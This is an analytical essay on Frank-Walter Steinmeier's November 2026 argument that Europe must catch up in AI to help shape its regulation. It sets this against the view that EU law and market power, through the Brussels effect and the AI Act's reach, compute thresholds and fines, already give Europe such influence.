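# Steinmeier's argument that Europe cannot say no to AI

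## What Steinmeier said and when he said it

Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the Federal President of Germany, argues that Europe must catch up with the United States and China in artificial intelligence if it wants a say in the rules for it. German news agencies reported this view on Sunday, 1 November 2026. Europe has a large market and a habit of regulating technology, but few of the leading AI companies, and Europeans disagree about what it should do about systems that others build. Some think Europe can set rules through its laws and the size of its market, without leading in AI itself. Others want governments to slow AI development down or refuse parts of it. Steinmeier disagrees with both groups because he thinks Europe must be strong in AI to influence it.

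### The reports of 1 November 2026

*Steinmeier* (2026), a report by the German financial news agency dpa-AFX, gives the central claim in indirect speech. The president believes that Europe has to catch up with the United States and China in AI in order to help decide on its regulation as well. The German verb is "mitbestimmen", to share in a decision. Germans know the noun, Mitbestimmung, from labour law, which gives employees seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, where they can vote but cannot decide alone. If Steinmeier chose the word himself, his goal is fairly modest, since he wants Europe to have a say in the rules rather than set them for the whole world.

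The sentence also doesn't specify which rules he means. Europe can regulate AI inside its own market without anyone's permission, so the claim makes most sense for rules that governments would have to agree on together, or for decisions that Washington and Beijing make about the companies on their soil. He could also mean that Europe's own laws become less effective when the technology comes from elsewhere. The paraphrase fits both readings, which call for different evidence. It does make clear that catching up is a means to having a say over regulation, though the word "auch" (as well) leaves room for other goals, such as growth or security.

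A second report from the same day, *Steinmeier nennt KI Technologiefrage des 21. Jahrhunderts* (2026), contains the only direct quotation in either agency's summary. Steinmeier called AI the "technology question of the 21st century" and warned of its possible consequences for democratic societies. He wants Europe to catch up even though he sees these dangers. Worry about democracy is a reason to want influence over AI, but people who share that worry can still dispute his way of gaining influence.

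The best-known phrase, that Europe "cannot say no" to AI, appears without quotation marks in dpa-AFX's headline and may be an editor's wording. Neither summary names the interview, speech or event at which Steinmeier spoke. The phrase makes a stronger claim than the sentence beneath it, because someone could accept that strong AI gives Europe a say over the rules and still believe that Europe is free to reject the technology. "Kann nicht" is also ambiguous, in German as in English. It can mean that Europe has no power to keep AI out, or that Europe could keep it out but could not bear the consequences.

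Steinmeier's remarks appeared the day before the federal government opened a two-day digital summit in Berlin on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, warned there against being left behind (Deutschlandfunk, *Digitalgipfel der Bundesregierung hat begonnen*, 2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz, also in Berlin, called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" (Stanciuc, *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*, 2026). Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of Europe as a whole, to use and control key digital technology without depending on a foreign government or company. It is unclear whether Steinmeier timed his remarks for the summit, but he and the government were arguing for a similar course.

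### What there is to catch up with

"Distance" in AI can refer to several things, and the dpa-AFX summary attaches no measure to it. Three terms help to pull them apart.

The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images or other data, compares its output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights to make the next output slightly better. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, so a model that matched today's best would no longer count as one after competitors released better models. A European developer could therefore improve its models every year without getting closer to the frontier.

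Most companies with frontier models keep the weights private. Customers send requests to the company's servers, and the company can change the model, raise the price or close an account. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and adapt them. Publishing the weights doesn't make a model fully open, because the developer may still keep the training data and methods secret. A European hospital or ministry that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer later decides, but it needs machines to run it and has no claim on the next version.

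People in the field call those machines compute, meaning the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train models and that they or their customers use to run them. Developers train frontier models only occasionally, and each one takes a great many chips working together for weeks or months. Running a model takes much less compute for each request, but the need is constant and grows with every user and task. A country might therefore have enough compute to run somebody else's model for its own offices and factories, but not nearly enough to train a competitor to it.

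Europe could be behind in the models it makes, the compute it has, or how much its firms and administrations use AI. Progress on one of these need not bring progress on the others. For example, widespread use of American models would make European companies more productive without changing Europe's position as a maker of AI. If Steinmeier's point is about influence over the rules, it is not obvious which of the three would give Europe that influence.

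### What a Federal President can do about it

Steinmeier has very little control over this. The Federal President is Germany's head of state, but the Basic Law, the constitution of 1949, gives the office few powers of decision because the strong presidency of the Weimar Republic had helped bring that republic down. A special assembly elects the president for a five-year term, with one consecutive re-election allowed. Half of the assembly's members come from the Bundestag, the federal parliament, and half are delegates from the states.

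The president represents Germany abroad and formally concludes its treaties, while the government makes foreign policy. He appoints federal judges and officials, grants pardons, proposes a chancellor to the Bundestag and can dissolve it in narrowly defined situations. Steinmeier dissolved parliament in December 2024, after Chancellor Olaf Scholz lost a vote of confidence. Most of the president's official acts take effect only when the chancellor or a minister countersigns them. He cannot introduce a bill, direct a ministry or spend money on data centres.

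The president can affect technology law through his power to refuse to sign a federal law he finds unconstitutional. Presidents have rarely refused. In 2020, Steinmeier delayed signing a law against online hate that required social networks to report certain posts to the federal police, because its rules on access to user data did not meet constitutional standards. He signed it in 2021, after parliament fixed those rules.

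Even this power mostly does not extend to AI, because the European Union makes most of the AI law that applies in Europe, chiefly through its AI Act of 2024. An EU regulation applies in Germany directly, without the president's signature. When the EU's heads of state and government meet in Brussels, the chancellor represents Germany. The German government is itself somewhat impatient with the AI Act. Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026) reported that Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary in the digital ministry, called it very complicated in September 2026.

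A Federal President exerts influence through addresses, visits, invitations and public standing, and by custom keeps out of day-to-day party politics. Steinmeier also has some standing from his two periods as foreign minister before he took office in 2017. His second term ends in March 2027, and he cannot run for a third consecutive term. A caption in Rhein-Zeitung's *Steinmeier* (2026), on his state visit to France in October, notes that he and President Emmanuel Macron both leave office in the coming year. By early December, the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Steinmeier wirbt in Israel für Zweistaatenlösung* (2026) was describing his trip to Jerusalem as a farewell visit. The November statement is best read as advice from a departing head of state. It commits no one, and no budget or bill follows from it.

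### From public debate to the means of production

Steinmeier came to AI through his concern about the health of democratic debate. In November 2019 he took part in a discussion at Harvard on the ethics of the digital transformation. He began by asking what online platforms such as Twitter and Facebook do to the way people in a democracy argue with one another, a question he described as key to his presidency. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *German President Steinmeier discusses digital technology ethics at BKC event* (2019), he tied the future of liberal democracy to the answer.

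He returned to the theme on 10 July 2024 at the Forum Bellevue, a discussion series he hosts at his official residence in Berlin, in a session on whether the digital public sphere calls for a new Enlightenment. *Digitale Öffentlichkeit* (Steinmeier, 2024) opens with a question from the journalist Frank Schirrmacher, who had died ten years earlier. Schirrmacher had asked whether an age of "technological totalitarianism" had begun, in which the digital machine would "entmündigen" people, or deprive them of the standing to judge and act for themselves. Immanuel Kant defined Enlightenment in 1784 as the way out of "Unmündigkeit", a related word for the condition of those who let others think for them. Schirrmacher's question expresses the fear that machines could lead people back into that condition.

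According to the Bundespräsidialamt (2024), the president's office, the guests then discussed which information can still support a public debate despite disinformation and deepfakes (fabricated images, sound or video that pass for real), and how to shape technological development in line with democratic values. Steinmeier partly answered these questions on another occasion, covered in Bloomberg's *German President Steinmeier Warns of AI’s Risk to Democracies*. He said people should learn to scrutinise AI output and recognise texts and images that AI has altered or invented, and that societies should develop ethical and legal frameworks to oversee the technology. He worried that false information now spreads fast enough to frighten the public, discredit science and unsettle financial markets.

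In June 2026 Steinmeier's office warned against the misuse of AI in politics. The warning followed press reports that Mario Voigt, who heads the state government of Thuringia, and Wildberger, the digital minister, had used AI to draft speeches and articles. *Steinmeier warnt vor KI-Missbrauch in der Politik* (2026) cites the magazine Der Spiegel as its source for the warning. Steinmeier argued that elected politicians should never hand their judgement over to automated text generation, because voters must be able to trust that a politician stands behind the words. He also said that AI must remain a tool and needs human correction because it makes mistakes. The office said of human reflection and critical judgement that "no machine can replace this capability", in the English version published in osna.fm's *German President Warns Against Political Misuse of AI*.

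The office also said that Steinmeier does not write speeches with AI. His staff may use it for research, alongside other sources, but not to draft any part of a speech or greeting. This shows that he sees room to refuse AI in particular cases, whatever "cannot say no" means for Europe as a whole. In a speech in Lindau on 28 June, he said that AI must be used but must remain a tool under human control.

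None of these statements about AI depends on who builds it. A school can teach pupils to doubt a chatbot's answer, and a minister can write his own speeches, whether the model comes from California, Hangzhou or Paris. Steinmeier had discussed suppliers separately, in a March 2026 speech on reducing dependence on the United States. In November he combined the two concerns. Human control had meant users being careful, backed by ethical and legal limits. Now it also required Europe to be strong in AI, which is much more expensive and which teachers, speechwriters and presidents cannot achieve through their own good conduct.

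## The case for catching up in order to have a say

In the one sentence that the agencies passed on, Steinmeier stated a conclusion and gave little of his reasoning. A fuller argument for it could run as follows:

1. Other countries will go on developing AI whether or not Europe takes part.
2. The countries whose companies build the strongest systems will largely set the rules for them.
3. Europe has interests, including the health of its democracies, that Washington and Beijing will not protect.
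4. Europe is able to build strong systems of its own, and soon enough to matter.

Conclusion: Europe should build strong AI in order to have a say over its regulation.

Only the conclusion is clearly Steinmeier's. He also worries about democracy, but the agencies did not report him as claiming that the United States and China would neglect it. The belief that AI will go on without Europe is close to the headline phrase "cannot say no", which may be an editor's. His sentence implies something about who sets the rules, but he needs only the weak claim that Europe has more of a say with strong AI than without it. The claim that Europe can catch up comes from other German politicians.

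### Why the argument needs each premise

American and Chinese companies already have chips, staff and customers. If Europe banned frontier models, these companies would lose a rich market, but they could carry on training, and each would still fear that a rival might overtake it. If AI development would instead slow down a lot without European customers and engineers, Europe could influence AI by staying out, and it would give up that influence by joining the race.

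The argument works only if Europe cannot stop AI alone but can still help to steer it. If nobody could change the course of AI, a say over the rules would be pointless. Wildberger, the digital minister, made a related point about work in November. When he responded to Elon Musk's prediction of a future without paid employment, he said that no law of nature makes this happen, because people can shape the process, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Shake Hands mit Maschine* (2026).

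Steinmeier's argument depends on the builders of AI setting its rules. They would do so partly because they make many decisions before any regulator sees the product, such as which requests a model refuses and which tests it must pass before release. A government with frontier companies in its territory can also inspect them and order changes early, while other governments may learn about a model when the public does. And in negotiations, a government has more to offer if it could build a dangerous system and agrees not to. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons and barred all other members from having them. The example is imperfect, since Ireland, which never had a bomb, started the diplomacy that led to the treaty. If the builders do not set the rules, Steinmeier's reason for Europe to want strong AI fails,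 though Europe might still want it for other reasons.

There is some evidence that Washington and Beijing put their own politics first. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. The American order is much narrower because it covers only government purchases, but a company may not want to train a separate model for one customer. If Europeans could trust one of the two governments to protect them, they could adopt its rules, as many small countries accept aircraft that American or European authorities have certified.

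If Europe cannot catch up, the rest of the argument still shows that it has a problem, but spending money on frontier models would not solve it. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich* (2026) reports that on 30 November Wildberger said he considered a European catch-up possible. But even a one-in-ten chance would count as possible, and whether Europe should pay for that chance depends on the price and on what else the money could do.

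Even if all four premises hold, Europe might not use its new influence for the interests that justified seeking it. A government with a frontier company at home has a reason to regulate it lightly. Something like this happened in November 2023, when France and Germany, each with a young AI developer to protect (Mistral and Aleph Alpha), joined Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act. They wanted codes of conduct instead. A defender of Steinmeier's view can answer that European voters could at least punish their own governments for this, whereas they have no vote in Washington or Beijing.

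### Who holds the view in Germany

The federal government is the most powerful backer of catching up in Germany, although its members mostly give different reasons from Steinmeier's. They came close to his at a Franco-German summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Wildberger and the French economy minister, Roland Lescure, agreed there that Europe's future would depend on who leads and who follows, according to heise's *European Digital Summit*. Their claim covers more than regulation, but it includes the same idea that followers have to live with what leaders decide.

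The official aim of that summit was to make Europe less dependent on third parties, and the Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* presented investment in key technologies and stronger European solutions as the way to do it. Some people in business wanted more, including Jan Oetjen, the head of the Berlin hardware maker Fritz, who urged the two governments to act uncompromisingly and, if necessary, alone. His company would probably gain if Europeans preferred European hardware. heise noticed differences between Berlin and Paris and doubted that they would be tough enough together.

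At its meeting in Neuhardenberg, east of Berlin, in August 2026, the German government aimed to catch up considerably in AI and become number three, and had apparently given up on a real top position, according to *Bundesregierung will bei KI aufholen* (2026). The meeting discussed the gap facing European models, so the third place is presumably Europe's, behind the United States and China. Europe could be third and still be very far behind. But third place suits Steinmeier's aim quite well, because a party can share in a decision without being the strongest, as long as the stronger ones have a reason to include it.

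In September the German government rejected the idea of slowing AI development, which leading American AI companies had raised (*Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa*, 2026). A day later Jarzombek, Wildberger's state secretary, warned that Europe could become a spectator. He called on companies to invest more in AI data centres and treated this as a question of sovereignty (*Staatssekretär*, Ostfriesen-Zeitung).

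On 25 September the Bundestag held an "Aktuelle Stunde" on AI regulation, a short topical debate that ends without a vote. The Greens, who are in opposition, had put it on the agenda. Speakers from several parliamentary groups thanked them, which suggests that the wish to discuss regulation crossed party lines, though not that the groups agreed on what to do. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) put "more control and sovereignty" in its headline and picked out two questions: whether developers in Germany have enough freedom, and what becomes of the state's promise to protect people. Someone who accepts Steinmeier's argument can see freedom for developers as helping to protect people, because strong developers at home would help the state keep its promise, but politicians often treat the two as opposites.

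The digital summit of 2 and 3 November was much larger. The evening before, Knauth (2026) reported in *Regierung lädt zu Digitalgipfel* that the digital ministry expected more than 1,000 guests, including ministers from Europe and Canada. Chancellor Merz told them that "we must, we want to become front-runners", a more ambitious goal than the third place of ten weeks earlier. He may have been thinking of areas such as robotics and industrial AI, where Germany has many manufacturers, and he shook hands with a humanoid robot from the German company Neura Robotics. He also promised more computing capacity in Germany (*Digitalgipfel* (2026)). Euronews' *Merz beim Digitalgipfel* (2026) reports that he described AI as an automated ability to solve problems and called for German autonomy and work with like-minded partners.

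The government's AI task force presented its final report at the same summit. The National Security Council had set up the task force in the summer under the digital ministry's leadership, so the government evidently regards AI as more than an economic matter. The task force warned that Germany could keep falling further behind the United States and China despite its strong research, and that the window for catching up "will soon close". It considers the next twelve to eighteen months decisive. Governments often announce such deadlines to win support for a plan, and the task force set this one for its own plan. But if the deadline is right, Germany would have to make its main choices by about May 2028.

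The task force's reasons were largely economic. *Im Takt der Wirtschaft* (Leisegang, 2026) notes that it expects AI to revive slow growth, make an ageing society more efficient and offset the shortage of skilled workers. Daniel Leisegang, who was critical of the whole event, is co-editor-in-chief of netzpolitik.org, a German news site that campaigns for digital rights. Much like the task force, Wildberger told the summit that Germany would manage its "comeback" only by embracing AI. On the second day he spoke of making the country an "AI land" by 2030 with speed and trust (Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026)).

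### Prosperity, independence and influence

These speakers want prosperity, independence and influence over rules. Each requires a different kind of catching up, though the speakers often talk as if one programme would deliver all three.

Prosperity depends on companies and public offices using AI well, and most of the task force's targets for 2030 concern such use. It wants at least 80 percent of large companies and 55 percent of small and medium-sized ones to use AI, and 90 percent of federal authorities to use at least one AI application for their core tasks. It also wants AI-based activity to make up more than 10 percent of economic output and the number of AI start-ups to triple. Germany could meet all these targets, including the one for start-ups, with American models. That might leave it with less say over the rules than before, because a government whose economy runs on foreign models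 will hesitate to quarrel with the suppliers.

Germany is independent if it could carry on after a supplier cut it off or changed the terms. A model somewhat behind the frontier could be good enough for this if Germans or trusted partners run it on machines they control. The task force's plan to strengthen alternatives to the large AI models, partly through closer work with France and Canada, serves this goal, and the computing capacity that Merz promised could serve it too. Canada's part in the plan also shows that the government wants to choose whom it depends on, rather than make everything in Germany or even in Europe.

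Leisegang describes a double strategy in which the German government relies on the leading US models for now while it promotes German models meant to compete with them later. He thinks this weakens what Merz and President Macron had called for a year earlier, and he adds that the government spends only a fraction of what US corporations invest. I think relying on US models first is defensible from the government's point of view, because German companies would lose business if they waited for a domestic model that might never arrive. But the longer companies and ministries arrange their work around American models, the more it will cost them to switch.

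Self-sufficiency is not enough to give Europe influence over what others do. Europe could run modest models of its own that no one else could cut off, and still be unable to affect what Washington requires of American developers. To have influence, it would need something that other governments want or have to take into account. That might be a frontier company under European law or an institute that tests models better than any other. The institute would cost far less, so one can accept that technical strength brings influence without concluding that Europe must build frontier models. None of the task force targets above measures either kind of influence.

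Catching up can also conflict with Steinmeier's aim of helping to make the rules, because the German government would give up some rules in order to catch up. Edinger (2026) reported in *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«*, for the left-wing daily Junge Welt, that Merz promised at the Hannover Messe, an industrial fair, in April 2026 to loosen the AI Act and exempt industrial AI from it. The government also wants to weaken the EU's data protection law so that AI companies can train models on personal data, according to Leisegang, who objects that the dominant American and Chinese companies would gain the most.

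These two positions are compatible if the rules Berlin gives up matter less than those it hopes to help write. This is plausible for factory equipment, since whether the AI Act covers a milling machine's maintenance software has little to do with who controls frontier models. It is harder to believe for personal data, because privacy is one of the interests Europe supposedly needs influence to defend.

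### Democracy as the reason for wanting rules

Steinmeier's warning about democratic societies gives his argument its purpose. Christoph Neuberger, a communication scholar at the Free University of Berlin, also spoke about AI's risks for democracy on national public radio the morning the summit opened. He argued in Deutschlandfunk's *Digitalgipfel in Berlin* (2026) that Europe must create its own "Gegenmodelle" (counter-models) to the United States and China.

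The German word means counter-models in the sense of different ways of doing something, not language models in particular, so Neuberger's demand differs from a call to catch up. If a European company matched the best American chatbot by copying its design and business, Europe would close part of the gap without offering a counter-model. A chatbot from a group of public broadcasters that showed its sources and carried no advertising might be a counter-model even if it were well behind the frontier.

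Steinmeier puts much weight on careful users, but democracy also needs rules for developers because some problems are hard for users to detect. Suppose millions of people ask the same chatbot about the parties' tax plans before an election. A user who checks the answer may catch an invented figure, but is much less likely to notice which plans it leaves out or that everyone else is getting the same slant. Only the developer, or someone else with access to the model, can test for this across thousands of questions. A government that wants such tests needs some power over the developer, and this is probably the best democratic reason for wanting a say. The same reasoning applies to European developers, who could slant their models just as easily.

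There was little of this at the digital summit. Merz did speak of an enormous shift of power and resources, and the summary by his party, the CDU, presented human values as the speech's central message (Kerl (2026), in *Merz*). But Leisegang found that the rest of the speech mostly expressed hope that AI would solve problems in every area of society. In his view, the government wasted the chance to debate how politics could shape the shift of power Merz described, and civil society groups, which might have pressed for that debate, were largely absent. His complaint also bears on Steinmeier's argument, because if Germany catches up mainly for growth, it may gain a say over the rules before it has worked out which rules it wants.

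## The case for setting rules through law and market power

Some Europeans think the European Union (EU) already has the influence over AI that Steinmeier wants. Foreign AI companies would like to sell to its roughly 450 million people, most of them well off by world standards, and the EU can attach conditions to those sales. If that is right, the second premise of the argument for catching up is false. A government could set rules for the strongest AI systems because companies want to sell them on its territory, even if nobody builds them there. Europe could then stay out of an expensive race and spend some of the money it saves on good regulators.

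### How EU rules spread abroad

The best-known account of this power comes from Anu Bradford, a Finnish-American law professor at Columbia University. She described the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread beyond the EU because foreign companies adopt them to keep access to its market. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that only the EU could regulate world markets on its own across several areas of law, from competition and privacy to health and the environment. The effect works through markets rather than through agreements between governments or threats of sanctions, according to *The Brussels Effect*, a Columbia Law School article about her work.

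Suppose the EU bans a chemical in toys. A Chinese manufacturer that wants to sell in Europe has to leave the chemical out of the toys it ships there. If a second production line would cost more than leaving the chemical out of all its toys, children in Peru get the safer toy too, even though Peru didn't require it. The manufacturer may later ask its own government to adopt the European rule, so that its domestic rivals have the same costs.

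Bradford (2014) set this power against the usual picture of Europe as a power of the past, with weak armies, a shrinking share of the world economy and trouble speaking with one voice. Much the same picture lies behind German worries about AI. But a market does not have this effect automatically, and Bradford names five conditions for it:

1. Market size. Foreign companies would lose too much by giving up the jurisdiction's consumers.
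2. Regulatory capacity. The jurisdiction has officials who can write detailed rules, and legal powers to punish companies that break them.
3. Strict standards. Its politicians want tougher rules than other governments do, so a company that meets them usually meets everyone else's as well.
4. Inelastic targets. Companies can't escape the rules by moving. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while financial capital can go to another country overnight.
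5. Non-divisibility. Companies find it impractical, for legal, technical or economic reasons, to make one version for the strict market and another for the rest of the world.

In an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, a law journal, Bradford said that a jurisdiction must meet all the conditions and that she considered the EU the only one that did. She also called regulatory power a conscious choice, because a large market is of little use to a government that doesn't build the institutions to go with it.

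The standard example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, and authorities can fine them up to 4 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. Shortly before it took effect, Microsoft announced that it would extend the law's main rights, such as seeing and deleting one's own data, to its consumer customers everywhere. Brazil passed a similar law a few months later. Japan accepted extra safeguards for European data so that the European Commission, the EU's executive, would let personal data flow there freely. The EU obtained those safeguards through something closer to an ordinary negotiation than to a market effect.

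Facebook did the opposite of Microsoft. Until 2018, its Irish subsidiary was responsible for all users outside the United States and Canada. Facebook then moved about 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to its American parent company, where the GDPR would not protect them. It could easily sort accounts by country, so the fifth condition did not hold. How far AI rules spread will depend on whether developers can divide their products in the same way.

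### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

The AI Act follows the GDPR in covering companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. *Article 2* of the amended text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". It also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. A firm in Singapore that ranks job applicants for a German employer must follow the Act even if its software runs entirely outside Europe.

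But the Act has wide exceptions. It does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. If a company used its strongest model only inside its own laboratory and offered Europeans a weaker one, the Act would mostly not apply to the stronger model. Access to the European market gives companies a reason to make products safe for Europeans, but it gives Brussels much less influence over what happens inside a foreign laboratory or army. Some of the rules Steinmeier may have in mind would have to cover those activities.

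For products, the most important legal category is the general-purpose AI model, the EU's term for a model that can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rough numerical test for this category. A model normally counts if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The test has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if training it took 10²⁴ operations, because it can do just one narrow task.

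Every provider of such a model must document how the model works and give the documents to companies that build on it and, on request, to the authorities. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the material used for training. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply the documents, unless the model is among the most advanced.

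The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", meaning dangers specific to the most advanced models that could affect the whole European market. The European Commission counts the loss of control over a model among these dangers. The provider has to test the model for them, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It also has to notify the Commission, and according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty begins while the provider is still developing the model. Providers can show that they comply by following an official code of practice or in some other adequate way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

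### A worked example of the compute threshold

Developers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer runs the model to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

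Take a model with 400 billion parameters that its developer trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 3.6 times the threshold, so the extra duties apply. The developer would have crossed it after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through training. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family was almost exactly this size in July 2024, so these numbers are realistic and rather old.

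The formula also reproduces one of the Commission's examples. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* cites a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the Commission gives 7.5 × 10²² operations. This is just below the lower threshold, which applies to general-purpose models.

For many newer models, only the parameters used for each token count toward the compute estimate. V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet V3 was one of the best open-weight models when it came out. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It can therefore designate a model below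 the threshold as a systemic risk, and the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it isn't one.

### Fines and inspections

Providers of general-purpose models risk a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, if they break these rules. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists this ceiling and others, the highest being 7 percent or 35 million euros for practices that the Act bans. At the 3 percent ceiling, a developer with a turnover of 50 billion euros could owe up to 1.5 billion euros. That would hurt, but the company might still pay it if compliance cost more or delayed an important release.

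Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a foreign company has its European headquarters is mainly responsible for that company. For many American companies this is Ireland, and critics have long complained that Irish cases take years. Central enforcement for AI models removes that bottleneck, but it depends heavily on a single office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, make a provider restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

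The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave the AI Office further powers in July 2026. The office now also supervises most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. A frontier developer's chatbot is the typical case. The office can order access to such a system, search business premises, copy records and question staff. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a developer with an annual turnover of 50 billion euros, that is at most almost 7 million euros a day.

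However, the officials may enter premises only in the EU. Most people who train American frontier models work in the United States, and their employers could keep the important records there. The AI Office would then have to rely on written questions, tests of the finished model and the threat of penalties. These are serious tools, but American inspectors could also visit the companies in person.

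### Which AI rules would spread

Many of the AI Act's requirements for frontier developers are hard to confine to Europe. A developer spends heavily to train one large model, then sells it nearly everywhere. If the AI Office makes it test that model for usefulness in building weapons, the results apply in every other country too. Security is an even clearer case, because a thief needs to steal the weights only once, so strong protection in Frankfurt would make no sense if the copies in Oregon were poorly guarded.

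Other duties are easier to confine to Europe. A developer can show only European users a notice that they are talking to a machine, and it can set filters by country. It could also delay a new model's European release for a few months while it finishes the paperwork, or not offer the model there at all. So Bradford's mechanism should be fairly strong for testing and security and weak for most of what users see. Testing and security are also what governments worried about dangerous AI would want to regulate, but the EU can insist on them only for models that developers want to sell to Europeans.

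### What the digital omnibus postponed

On 19 November 2025, the day after the Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package to simplify its digital laws. The part on AI became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the largest group of duties would have applied. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, by Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, compares the old and new dates, some of which are in the table.

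| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
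| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The long delays concern "high-risk" systems, the legal category for AI used where a mistake can seriously harm someone. Examples include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The omnibus also exempts machinery from most of the Act. A separate law on machines will cover it instead, and the Commission must add AI requirements to that law by August 2028. This partly delivers the exemption for industrial AI that Chancellor Merz promised in Hannover in April. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, described the May deal behind the new law as a softening of the Act, although the negotiators had added a ban on tools for making sexualised deepfakes.

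The delay matters less for Europe's influence over frontier developers than it seems to. It mostly gives more time to employers, schools, banks and manufacturers in Europe, and to foreign companies that supply them. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, and the Commission got its enforcement powers on schedule. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, but that deadline was in the original law.

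The reasons for the delay are more worrying for anyone who relies on European law. In the regulation's preamble, EU lawmakers explain that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities. Companies would have had to prove that they met requirements before anyone had worked out what meeting them involved. This is a failure of regulatory capacity, Bradford's second condition, and the lawmakers also ask the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Companies may now put off complying in the hope that the EU will move the next deadline again.

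### Whether the rules hold Europe back

Jarzombek, the digital ministry's state secretary, thinks Europe has concentrated too much on regulation. On the radio in September 2026, he complained that the complicated AI Act had not brought AI developers to Europe. He also argued that only the United States and China were players in the debate about AI's dangers. Because Europe had no models as powerful as theirs, he placed it "somewhere between moderator and playing field", according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. This second argument is close to Steinmeier's and contradicts the idea that a large market is enough to let Europe set the rules.

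Supporters of the Act did raise the hope Jarzombek mentions. When negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, called it a "launchpad" for European start-ups and researchers. Jarzombek can fairly say that little has come of that hope. But to blame the Act for Europe's position, one would have to show that it drove developers away, not just that it failed to attract them.

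The order of events makes it difficult to blame the AI Act for Europe's lag in AI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Act was still a draft and American companies were already well ahead. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and most of those on high-risk systems have not begun yet. Investors may have stayed away in anticipation, since the Commission published its first draft in April 2021, but it is probably too early for a good study of the size of any such effect.

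Britain, Canada and Japan have no law like the AI Act, and none of them has an independent company that competes with the leading American ones. Britain came closest with DeepMind, but its founders sold it to Google in 2014, long before anyone had drafted an AI law. These cases suggest that capital, energy and the size of the home market matter more in building leading AI companies than the Act does. The comparison is rough, because these countries differ from the EU in many other ways, and Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU.

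The GDPR has been in force for longer, and the evidence on it favours the critics. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the apps to disappear and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps may have had little value, and a two-person app business is very different from a company building a frontier model. Still, the study is decent evidence that European technology rules can keep small companies from starting.

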